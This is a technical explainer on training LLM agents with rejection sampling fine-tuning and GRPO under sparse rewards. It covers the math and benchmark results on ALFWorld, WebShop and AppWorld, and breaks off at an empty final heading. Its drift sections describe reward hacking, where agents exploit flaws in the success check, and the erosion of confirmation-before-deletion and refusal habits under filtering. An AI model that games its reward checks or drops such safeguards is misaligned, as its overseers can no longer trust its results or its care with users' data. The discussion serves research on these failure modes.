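# Training LLM agents on their own successful attempts: rejection sampling loops under sparse rewards, and how they drift

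## Agents, sparse rewards and learning from one's own successes

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on its own successful work. The model attempts a set of tasks many times, an automatic check discards the failed attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest. They can then repeat the process with the improved model. Researchers developed the method largely on mathematics problems, where an attempt is a single piece of text, and then applied it to agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps, reading an observation and choosing an action at each one. An agent often learns only at the end whether it has succeeded, and the method needs only that information. Most of the public evidence comes from open models of about 3 to 70 billion parameters and may not apply to the leading commercial models, whose developers publish little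 about how they train them.

### An agent at work

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a simulated house into a text game. The agent reads a description of the room and replies with a command. The version in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) has ten commands, including go to, take, put, open, heat and clean. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, a competent agent goes to the fridge, opens it, takes the potato, heats it in the microwave, walks to the countertop and puts it down. The game returns a sentence after each command. When a command fails, that sentence is "Nothing happens", with no explanation, and agents can get stuck there. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) shows an agent that kept issuing commands as though a sink held a pepper shaker when it didn't.

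A trajectory is the full record of the observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution π(a | c) over the next action a, given the context c, which is everything that has happened so far. Trajectories vary considerably in length. In a collection from *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), they average 13.3 rounds of interaction in ALFWorld and 5.1 in WebShop, a simulated online store.

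In the potato task, the agent scores 1 if a hot potato ends up on the countertop and 0 otherwise, even for a cold potato. This is a sparse reward, meaning a score that comes only at the end of an attempt and is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

WebShop is less tidy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled the store with 1.18 million real products and had crowd workers write 12,087 shopping instructions. One of their examples asks for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that are good in the rain and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks options and clicks "buy", and only then does it get a score:

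r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is right) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The factor r_type lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price, so a shoe that matches everything but the colour earns 3/4. The reward is graded but still sparse, because the agent receives it only once per attempt.

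Training on such attempts requires a gate, the check that decides which trajectories enter the training data. WebShop counts only a score of 1 as success, and a gate with that threshold rejects the shoe in the wrong colour. If the threshold is 0.7, the gate admits the shoe, and the agent trains on that purchase as if it were correct.

Developers could instead score every step. In *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024) decided against this for agents that book hotels and trains by calling software tools. Scoring each turn of the conversation requires costly annotation or a second model as judge, and a reward that accumulated over the conversation encouraged the agent to make too many calls. They rewarded only the correct tool calls that a task required.

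### Credit assignment

A sparse reward does not show which step led to it. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

In a 30-step attempt at the potato task, suppose the agent picks up an apple at step 5. Its other 29 actions would have been right if it had picked up a potato. It searches sensibly, heats what it is carrying in the microwave and puts it in the proper place. The attempt scores 0, and because that score covers the whole trajectory, those 29 actions count as failures too. A training method that lowers the probability of failed attempts would make the agent less likely to open the fridge or use the microwave. Rejection sampling fine-tuning avoids that harm by dropping the attempt, but it also discards the 29 sound actions. Mistakes can also end up in the training data. If the agent notices the apple at step 12, swaps it for a potato and succeeds, the whole trajectory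 is kept and the agent trains on the mistake along with the recovery.

Discarding failed runs probably wastes many useful steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 trajectories of a software-repair agent by hand and found that even in failed runs, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. The sample is small, but it is not surprising that most steps in failed runs were sound.

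Long tasks make the problem worse because successes become rare. If an agent chooses correctly 97% of the time and any mistake makes the attempt fail, it completes a 30-step task in about 40% of attempts (0.97 to the power 30) and a 200-step task in about one in 440. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success rate. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts typical trajectories for agents that operate a computer through its screen at 50 to 200 steps, with a single reward at the end.

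### The loop

One pass of the procedure is a round:

1. Choose the tasks for this round.
2. Sample attempts. The agent tries each task several times, with enough randomness in its choices that the attempts differ.
3. Apply the gate, keeping the trajectories that pass and discarding the others.
4. Fine-tune the model on the trajectories that passed.
5. Test the new model on tasks that were not in the training set.
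6. Repeat from step 1 with the new model, or stop.

A rule for which tasks the agent trains on at each stage, usually from easier to harder, is a curriculum.

Step 4 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the developers adjust the model's parameters to make each next word of the example texts more probable. Xi and colleagues write the goal as maximising the average of r(τ) · log π(τ), where τ is a trajectory, r(τ) its reward and π(τ) the probability that the model produces it. When rewards are 0 or 1, failed attempts add nothing to the sum. Because π(τ) is a product of the probabilities of all the steps, training raises the probability of every thought and action in a successful trajectory, whether or not it contributed to the success.

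Reinforcement learning, in the broad sense, means adjusting a policy through trial and error to raise its expected reward, and the rejection sampling loop is a simple form of it. In work on language models, the term often refers more narrowly to methods that keep updating the policy on fresh attempts and usually learn from failures as well. Hu and colleagues name one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), among those behind most of the best screen-operating agents. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task, scores each against the others, and makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so.

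Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. One of the agents that Slinko and colleagues trained resolved 30.9% of its software issues per attempt and 45.8% at least once in seven attempts. If every issue had had the same 30.9% chance, seven independent attempts would have resolved about 92%. So the agent solves some issues nearly every time and others almost never, and a loop gets no training data from the second group.

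People make three parts of the loop: the tasks, the gate and the starting model. In WebShop, crowd workers wrote the instructions and researchers designed the reward formula. Xi and colleagues first trained their starting model to imitate 6,130 successful trajectories, collected from crowd workers and from stronger models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and kept those trajectories in the training data of every later round. The model makes the new trajectories, including all the reasoning in them. The common name for such methods, "self-improvement", can therefore mislead. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as iterative improvement without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows outside teachers, verifiers and reward models. The human contribution comes at the start, and any mistake in it then affects later rounds without supervision.

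### From board games to agents

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration on the board game Hex. A slow search program, the "expert", looks many moves ahead to pick good moves, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate them. The apprentice then guides the search, so the expert becomes stronger and produces better moves to imitate in the next round. The search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

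Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to reasoning in language. Their 6-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated. On a test of commonsense questions, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. They acknowledged that they had built on expert iteration, but noted the important difference that their expert is fixed. In Hex, the search improves every round and finds moves the apprentice would have missed, whereas an answer key can only be used to sort what the model has already produced. They found that the plain loop therefore stalls once the model stops solving new problems. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and then trained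 on that reasoning as though the model had never seen the answer.

Two papers from August 2023 established the method in its current form. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied a single round of it to school mathematics and called it rejection sampling fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions per question, then discarded wrong answers and near-duplicates. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when it was trained on solutions from a single model, and to 49.3% with solutions pooled from several models. The second gain came partly from the other models, so it is not purely a result of self-training.

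Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, worked on translation, where there is no single correct answer to check against. They filtered samples using a learned model that scores translations, and raised the score threshold step by step while fine-tuning on the same batch of samples. Later that year, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified the procedure for tasks with right-or-wrong answers and called it ReST-EM.

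The 2022 ReAct paper already applied a single pass of the procedure to agents, fine-tuning smaller models on 3,000 trajectories with correct answers from a 540-billion-parameter model. Fuller versions followed. Aksitov and colleagues combined ReAct with the self-training method ReST in "ReST meets ReAct". In 2024, Xi and colleagues ran the loop across many environments at once, and Lattimer and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own successful bookings. The share of conversations in which the Llama model made every required tool call rose from 34% to 50%. The much stronger GPT-4o, which had less room to improve, rose only from 83.1% to 84% in its best configuration.

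In April 2026, Slinko and colleagues called rejection sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training LLM agents, citing three software-engineering projects from 2025. In their own experiment, the student model learned from a stronger teacher's successful runs, not from repeated rounds of its own. Much of what is called rejection sampling fine-tuning in agent training works this way, so its results do not show what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own output.

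### Drift

Besides changing the success rate, fine-tuning on successes changes the model in ways the loop's designers did not intend. This drift takes three forms: narrowing, reward exploitation and loss of safety behaviour.

Narrowing is a loss of variety, either in the tasks a policy can solve or in the ways it solves them. An agent that always finds its potato in the fridge may stop looking elsewhere and fail in a kitchen where potatoes are in a cupboard. Yuan and colleagues' models produced the kind of data that can lead to narrowing, with many correct solutions but few distinct ones. Out of 100 samples per question, their 7-billion-parameter model gave 53 correct solutions, about 5 of them distinct. Their 33-billion-parameter model gave 89, fewer than 3 of them distinct, and fine-tuning on that model's solutions brought no improvement.

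Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means earning the proxy reward (what the gate measures) without earning the true reward (whether the agent did the task as intended). WebShop takes product attributes from titles and descriptions, so a sneaker listed as "waterproof" earns the point even if it leaks, and an agent could learn to choose products for their listings rather than their actual qualities. Gulcehre and colleagues saw exploitation in translation when they used a conventional reinforcement learning method instead of their own. The model quickly found the weaknesses of two automatic quality scores, and its translations could get worse as the scores rose. Milder mismatches between the two rewards exist before any training. When Yao and colleagues inspected correct answers from their ReAct agent, 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning, which a gate that tests only the answer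 would accept.

The third form, loss of safety behaviour, is the easiest to overlook. An agent earns no reward for refusing a harmful instruction or asking before it deletes a file. If doing so makes it fail the task, the gate discards an attempt in which it behaved well. The early papers offer more warnings than measurements. *Re-ReST* (2024), on self-training for language agents, cautions that the procedure can amplify biases already in the model. The evidence that unmeasured qualities can suffer is firmer for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often improves accuracy at the expense of calibration.

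The meaning of "drift" varies between papers. Some use "policy drift" only for a mismatch in reinforcement learning, where the distribution that attempts come from moves away from the one an update assumes. Singh and colleagues use "drift" for the distance between the trained model and the base model. A model can move far from its base without losing anything its designers wanted to keep, so that distance is at most a warning sign of drift in the wider sense.

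## What training on successes does to the model

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, and we can use the mathematics connecting the two to predict which behaviours a loop will strengthen and how quickly.

### The first step of fine-tuning

For a given task, let p be the pass rate, the probability that one attempt by the current policy passes the gate. It equals the sum of π(τ) over all trajectories τ that pass. To raise p, developers can follow its gradient ∇p, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises p fastest. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, the gradient can take this form:

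∇p = Σ r(τ) · ∇π(τ) = Σ π(τ) · r(τ) · ∇log π(τ)

The last expression is an average over the policy's own attempts, so developers can estimate it without listing every possible trajectory. They sample N attempts, compute r(τ) · ∇log π(τ) for each and take the mean. This is REINFORCE, a policy gradient method (Williams, 1992). With rewards of 0 and 1, failed attempts contribute nothing, leaving the sum of ∇log π(τ) over the successes, divided by N. Supervised fine-tuning on the successes computes the same sum, up to a constant factor that acts like a change in the learning rate. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls this version "1–0 Reinforce" and notes that it is equivalent to sampling from the model and fine-tuning only on the correct answers.

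The match with REINFORCE is exact only for the first step. After that, the model has changed but training continues on the old attempts, whereas REINFORCE would sample new ones. The match also requires fine-tuning the same model that made the attempts. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model in every round, so from the second round onwards even their first step is not strictly a policy gradient step.

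Most reinforcement learning methods also subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward for the task. On a task with a 70% pass rate, a success then counts as +0.3 and a failure as −0.7. The filter has no baseline, so a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. On average, this doesn't change the update's direction, because ∇log π(τ) averages to zero over the policy's own attempts. Training only on successes still makes failures less likely, since probabilities must sum to one. With few samples, however, omitting the baseline makes a considerable difference. If the agent always passes a task, ∇p is zero and there is nothing to learn, but fine-tuning still makes the attempts in the batch more probable, and these updates cancel out only over many samples.

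### How much each task counts

Training on every success follows the gradient of the average pass rate. Easy tasks then supply most of the examples: ten attempts each at a task with a 90% pass rate and one with a 10% pass rate yield about nine trajectories from the first and one from the second. Developers who want each task to contribute equally can average over the successes within each task. The expected update for a task then becomes

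average of ∇log π(τ) over successes = ∇p / p = ∇log p

This is the gradient of the log success probability, and it multiplies each task's ∇p by 1/p. Doubling a pass rate from 1% to 2% raises the log probability as much as doubling it from 50% to 100%. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that a loop optimizes this objective exactly if it samples each task until it has a fixed number of successes.

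Most loops instead make a fixed number of attempts, M, and skip a task if none succeeds. Davis and Recht's formula for this case implies that the weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)^M) / p, which is pass@M divided by pass@1. This weight is at most M, so with ten attempts per task, a very hard task gets at most ten times the weight it has under the plain average. They also show that an idealised form of GRPO weights ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours both very hard and very easy tasks.

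| Pass rate p | Every success counts once | Equal tasks, unlimited attempts | Equal tasks, 10 attempts | GRPO, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain average. A sufficiently flexible model, fully trained, would solve every task under all of them. Agent training usually stops well before that point, so the weighting probably affects which tasks the model improves on first, though Davis and Recht caution that its practical effects are hard to guess.

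### A whole round as expectation-maximization

The gradient describes only the start of a round. To describe the whole round, Singh and colleagues use expectation-maximization, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between an E-step, which uses the current model to estimate the hidden part, and an M-step, which refits the model to that estimate.

Here the hidden part is the trajectory. Suppose someone learns that the agent succeeded at a task but not how. The E-step asks how probable each trajectory is, given the success. By Bayes' rule the answer is

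q(τ) = r(τ) · π_old(τ) / p

Sampling attempts and discarding the failures draws from this distribution directly, so there is no need to compute it. The M-step fine-tunes the model to bring π_new as close as possible to q. If both steps are exact, a round cannot lower the average of log p over the training tasks. It can still lower the pass rate on an individual task, and the guarantee does not cover tasks outside the training set.

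In the theory, dividing by p gives every task the same total weight in q. The usual recipe, as Singh and colleagues write its training objective, omits this division, so tasks with more successes get more weight.

ReST-EM differs from standard reinforcement learning mainly in where its data comes from. It samples once per round from a fixed policy, which is easier to run with large models, but the data becomes less relevant as fine-tuning proceeds. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes this problem with a bound. Fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, derived from the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, where x is the ratio of a trajectory's new probability to its old one. The two sides are equal when x is 1, but when the trajectory has become ten times as likely, x is 10 and the right-hand side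 is only 3.3. As the model moves further from the policy that generated the data, the training objective therefore becomes a poorer guide to the reward the model will earn.

### The idealised update

If the model fitted its data perfectly, π_new would equal q:

π_new(τ) = π_old(τ) · r(τ) / p

The new probability of a trajectory is proportional to its old probability times its reward. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved the same rule for single actions in an older algorithm that weights its training examples by reward. In their version, an action's new probability is its old probability times the expected reward after taking it, divided by the average expected reward from that situation.

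Suppose an agent passes the potato task by going straight to the fridge in 10% of attempts and by searching the cupboards first in 5%, and fails the other 85%. After a perfect update, it never fails. It goes straight to the fridge 67% of the time and searches the cupboards first 33%. The update removes the failures and scales up both successful routes by the same factor, so their ratio stays two to one.

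Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that always succeed, the old policy filtered to its successes is closest to the old policy in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. From their proof, the divergence is log(1/p), where p is the task's pass rate. This is 1 bit for a task with a 50% pass rate and 6.6 bits for one with a 1% pass rate. Even the smallest update that removes all failures therefore has to change the model's behaviour much more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

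In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions. Training on its own correct answers preserved its other abilities about as well as GRPO did, while training on correct answers from GPT-4o damaged them more. This suggests that training on a model's own successes harms its other abilities less than training on a teacher's. But the self-training run kept sampling new attempts during training, so the benefit may be smaller for a loop that samples once per round.

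If the outcome of each trajectory is fixed, a second perfect round on the same tasks changes nothing, because every attempt now passes and the model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own behaviour. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the general point that a successor trained perfectly to reproduce its predecessor's distribution is a copy. All the improvement in the loop comes from the gate, which adds no information when it rejects nothing. The theorem of Štrupl and colleagues similarly shows that the policy is certain to improve in a situation only if the actions it samples there differ in expected reward.

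### Why later rounds still help

Developers usually fine-tune for a few passes at a low learning rate, so the model moves only part of the way towards q and still fails some attempts, which the gate can remove in the next round. The samples are also incomplete, because rejection sampling fine-tuning can use only samples from the base model, and the check may reject many of them (*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, 2025). A later round samples from a policy that succeeds more often, so the same number of attempts yields more usable trajectories, including some that the first round was unlikely to find.

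Lessons also carry over between tasks. The idealised update treats each task separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. An agent that learns to open closed containers when looking for potatoes will probably also open them when looking for mugs. This matters most for tasks the agent has never solved. Multiplying a zero probability by a reward still gives zero, so in the idealised update the agent can never improve on such a task. In a real model, training on other tasks might raise its pass rate on the task from 0.1% to 5%. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success then rises from 2% to 64%, and any success can be used as training data in the next round.

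These effects explain why repeated rounds can work, but they do not guarantee that the rounds will work. Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated updates reach the best policy only when the policy can represent any distribution exactly, which a neural network cannot. Shenfeld and colleagues' convergence result allows imperfect fits as long as the total error over all rounds stays finite, but it too assumes a class of policies to which neural networks do not in general belong.

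### The odds rule

Trajectories that differ in detail often follow the same strategy, such as running the tests before submitting a code change. A strategy may succeed on some attempts and fail on others, because of chance or because tasks differ in ways the agent cannot see in advance. The number of trajectories it contributes to the training data is proportional to how often the agent uses it, times its pass rate. If the model reproduces those proportions, then for two strategies A and B,

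new odds of A to B = old odds × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the pass rates. Take two equally common strategies that pass 90% and 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.8, so after five rounds the odds are 1.8 to the power 5, or about 19 to 1:

| After round | Share of attempts using the weaker strategy | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
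| 1 | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 24% | 81% |
| 3 | 15% | 84% |
| 4 | 9% | 87% |
| 5 | 5% | 88% |

The table uses fixed pass rates for both strategies. This is reasonable if success depends on information the agent doesn't have, such as which cupboard holds the potato in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the agent instead learns to avoid the failures within each strategy, the ratio between the pass rates moves towards 1 and the shift slows down. In the extreme case, one perfect round of training removes every failure, so the odds stay at 1.8 to 1 and the weaker strategy still accounts for 36% of attempts. The shift slows further if training only partly fits the model to the successful attempts.

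Qin and Springenberg give a smaller example with two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. An agent that starts by choosing at random and trains once on its successes picks the better lever two thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 5/6. They attribute the shortfall to filtering, which they say can't use what failures reveal. This is slightly overstated, because removing the worse lever's failed pulls is what lowers its share of the training data. Further rounds of sampling and training would lower it again, so the agent would pick the worse lever a fifth of the time after the second round, a ninth after the third, and 3% after the fifth.

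To remedy this, they give more weight to trajectories that the model has come to favour during training. In effect, this adjusts the old sample to resemble what the current model would produce, which approximates further rounds without new attempts. In the lever example, the agent learns to choose the better lever every time. They warn that the weights can become extreme, so they limit them.

Small differences in pass rate change the mix of strategies slowly. If two equally common strategies pass 95% and 90% of the time, the weaker one still makes up 43% of attempts after five rounds. A good but rare strategy also takes time to spread. If it starts at 1% of attempts and passes 90% of the time, while the usual approach passes 30% of the time, the rare strategy reaches 21% of attempts after three rounds and 71% after five.

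The rule applies regardless of why a strategy passes. Suppose 2% of attempts exploit a flaw in the gate and always pass, while honest attempts pass 60% of the time. Exploits would make up 21% of attempts after five rounds and 77% after ten. Or suppose that in half its attempts an agent asks for confirmation before deleting files, and that this lowers its pass rate from 90% to 80%. The habit would shrink to 36% of attempts after five rounds, although nobody chose to discourage it. When two strategies have the same pass rate, the rule predicts that their shares stay the same, but in small samples one share can still grow by chance.

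### Does filtering avoid credit assignment?

In *Beyond Policy Optimization*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. They argue that filtering "circumvents" the credit assignment problem. In their view, a reward at the end of a long attempt carries too little information to show which steps mattered, but it separates successful attempts from failed ones without noise. An agent can therefore learn from the successful attempts without anyone working out which steps caused the success.

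The gradient identity is a strong reason to doubt this. The first step of fine-tuning on successes is the same update as REINFORCE without a baseline, so it has the same problems. Both give every action in a successful trajectory the same credit, so a reward that labels the whole trajectory perfectly may still be a very noisy label for its individual steps.

Removing failed runs lowers the share of mistakes in the training data but still leaves many. Slinko and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the steps of 10,000 trajectories from a software-repair agent, without telling it which had succeeded. It marked 4.1% of the steps in successful runs and 7.1% in failed ones as harmful. The true shares are probably higher, because on 444 steps that people had labelled by hand, the model found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. If those error rates held throughout,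 about 9% of the steps in successful runs and 15% in failed ones were harmful.

Over many attempts, however, the filter does favor good habits over bad ones. Suppose a harmful habit, such as editing a file without reading it first, appears in 40% of attempts and halves the chance of success. The odds of the habit start at 2 to 3, and each round of filtering halves them. The habit appears in 25% of the kept attempts in the first round, 14% in the second and 8% in the third. Attempts that contain the harmful step become rarer in the data because they fail more often, so the filter performs a slow, statistical kind of credit assignment without anyone identifying the step.

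How quickly filtering removes a habit depends on how much the habit affects success. A habit that lowers the pass rate by a tenth, say from 50% to 45%, and starts in 40% of attempts would still be in 33% of the kept ones after three rounds. A habit that wastes time without causing failure does not decline at all. If the agent always picks up the apple before swapping it for the potato, and still finishes within the step limit, every success contains the detour, so the gate has no cleaner trajectory to keep. Faster correction requires information about individual steps, such as the labels that Slinko and colleagues collected.

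The advantage of filtering is stability. A method that trains on failures by pushing their probabilities down can keep lowering log π(τ) without limit, which can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that removing the failures leaves an objective with an upper bound, which makes training stable. This may be part of why the filtering stage worked for Wang and colleagues, raising their average success rate from 85.2% to 88.2% with one or two rounds per environment. Most of their overall gain, from 44.9% to 80.6%, had come earlier, from training on reasoning that stronger models produced.

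At a 1% pass rate, ten attempts at a task all fail about 90% of the time, leaving the model no successes to train on. More elaborate policy gradient methods do not solve this. Davis and Recht stress that if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer, none of these algorithms can make progress.

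## Choosing between filtering and reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling fine-tuning and GRPO can start from the same model and use the same tasks and end-of-task score. They differ in how they use failed attempts and how often they sample new attempts. Rejection sampling usually runs in a few large rounds, while GRPO often runs for a hundred updates or more.

Two studies of agents got conflicting results with GRPO. Wang and colleagues found that GRPO made their agent worse and that filtering improved it. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, used GRPO alone to train a 14-billion-parameter model that reached the top of a public leaderboard in February 2026. Neither study ran a well-documented version of both methods under the same conditions.

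### The case for filtering: BPO

Wang and colleagues used a three-stage method, BPO, to train their 8-billion-parameter Llama agent. The first stage started with successful trajectories from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. GPT-4o used these as examples to write more reasoning, then condensed the reasoning at each step into a short plan. From this data, the Llama model learned to reason at length before each action but keep only the short plans in its context, which saves room on long tasks. In the second stage, GPT-4o invented new tasks and their solutions, and the agent trained on these from short to long.

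Only the third stage is a self-training loop, in which the training set D grows after each round k:

D_(k+1) = D_k ∪ successes from round k

Because new successes are added to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the agent's behavior changes more slowly.

The table shows success rates in percent. When an entry has two figures, the first is for tasks like those in training and the second is for unfamiliar tasks.

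| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.9 / 40.3 | 42.3 / 46.9 | 60.0 | 44.9 |
| After imitating the teacher's data | 77.9 / 82.1 | 76.3 / 77.7 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| After the invented tasks | 87.1 / 83.6 | 79.4 / 79.6 | 95.5 | 85.2 |
| After self-training | 87.9 / 89.6 | 83.2 / 85.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

On ScienceWorld, they also tried two methods that learn from failures, starting from a fine-tuned model with a success rate of 76.3/77.7. GRPO lowered the rate to 69.9/64.4, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, lowered it to 73.7/73.5. They concluded that sparse rewards do not give a stable learning signal for complex reasoning tasks.

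That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. GRPO's starting scores match those of the model after the first stage, so GRPO apparently never benefited from the invented tasks. The full method did, so its lead over GRPO reflects more than the choice between filtering and reinforcement learning. Self-training itself added 3.8 and 5.5 points on ScienceWorld. The paper also gives no settings for GRPO, even in the appendix, so readers cannot tell how many attempts it made per task, how long it trained, or whether it had a KL anchor, a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to a fixed reference model.

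Only about 3 of the 43 points that BPO gained on average came from self-training. The rest came from teacher-written data. The loop ran for two rounds on ScienceWorld and one on the other benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about longer loops. On ALFWorld, self-training solved only one more of the 140 familiar tasks and eight more of the 134 unfamiliar ones.

BPO reports a 97% success rate on WebShop but an average reward of only 67.5 out of 100, so "success" there must include attempts with less than a perfect score, perhaps any completed purchase. Measured by average reward across all benchmarks, self-training added only 1.4 points, from 77.8 to 79.1.

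### The case for reinforcement learning: CANOPY

Pu and colleagues worked with AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to operate nine simulated everyday apps. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final state of the apps passes every hidden test, and 0 otherwise. Other researchers had found that training on the hardest AppWorld tasks was harmful, and had added step-by-step rewards or expert demonstrations. Pu and colleagues argued that GRPO was sound but that people were running it badly in two ways.

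Sampling too few attempts per task is a problem for GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a task when all the attempts fail or all pass. At a 5% pass rate, a group of eight attempts contains both outcomes only 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32. Training repeatedly on a small set of tasks is also a problem, because it makes the policy's behaviour less varied just when groups with both outcomes are becoming rare.

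The CANOPY method addresses both problems with standard techniques. The researchers ran 90 rounds of training. In each round, they sampled 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, updated the model once on the whole batch, and then discarded the batch. They kept the hardest tasks and anchored the model to the original Qwen3-14B. They weighted every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote equally, so that long attempts counted in full.

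With a limit of 50 turns, the share of standard test tasks that the model completed rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With 100 turns allowed at test time, the trained model averaged 83.2% over four runs. The leaderboard figure of 86.9% comes from a single run with the 100-turn limit. On a harder test that includes apps absent from training, the average rose from 19.7% to 66.1% with 100 turns.

They then retrained the model six times, changing one part of the recipe each time. Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are, and a value near zero means the policy does almost the same thing every time.

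| Change to the recipe | Tasks completed | Difference | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1% | −5.4 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks dropped | 73.5% | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL anchor | 72.5% | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 | 0.156 |
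| Each batch used for two updates | 62.1% | −17.4 | 0.036 |

The runs with and without the anchor learned almost identically at first. After about step 70, entropy collapsed in the run without it and the score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the anchored run continued to improve and reached 87.3%. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), however, reports dropping the anchor because early experiments showed no benefit and slower training. Pu and colleagues suggest the results differ because an anchor matters most when training returns to the same few tasks, and their agent attempted each task 2,880 times.

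The ablations are less conclusive than they look in the table. Each variant had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown, and the 1.8-point effect of partial credit could easily be noise. The run with eight attempts per task also had a quarter of the total training data, which could explain part of its 16.4-point loss. The researchers say the most important remaining check is a comparison with equal data. Using each batch twice also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one, so stale data may not have caused the damage.

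The quality of the simulator may have mattered more than any of these settings. Similar runs levelled off near 47% until the team fixed faults that silently corrupted attempts, after which comparable recipes reached 73–74%. Broken infrastructure can therefore cause a poor reinforcement learning result, which is another reason to be cautious about a GRPO baseline with no reported details.

The approach also worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Qwen3.5-9B resolved 31.3% of them before training and 47.9% after, with every code repository in the test excluded from the training data. The researchers changed several settings for this domain, including 16 attempts per task, an anchor 100 times stronger, and a small penalty for producing no usable code change. The two experiments show that GRPO can succeed with only an end-of-task reward. Pu and colleagues did not run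 a filtering loop for comparison, so the results do not show that GRPO beats filtering.

### GRPO on BPO's benchmarks

Other studies have had more success with GRPO on two of BPO's three benchmarks. In *SAPO* (2026), GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B to 77.6% on ALFWorld and an average score of 79.3 out of 100 on WebShop. Wang and colleagues' BPO results for the same model are higher on ALFWorld (90.0/91.0) and lower on WebShop (an average reward of 65.2). The test conditions may differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

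ScienceWorld seems hard for GRPO. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) reports that GRPO without preparatory training scored 7.0 out of 100 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. In *AttnSR* (2026), GRPO completed 16.7% of ScienceWorld tasks, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) completed 28.6%. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward the agent can expect from each point in an attempt, which helps with credit assignment. Poor results with GRPO therefore don't imply that reinforcement learning in general performs poorly.

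The ranking of PPO and GRPO differs between papers. PPO beat GRPO on ALFWorld by 91.2% to 69.7% in *AttnSR*, but in *AgentWorld* (2026), GRPO did best of four reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, on the same benchmark. Differences in implementation probably matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Direct comparisons

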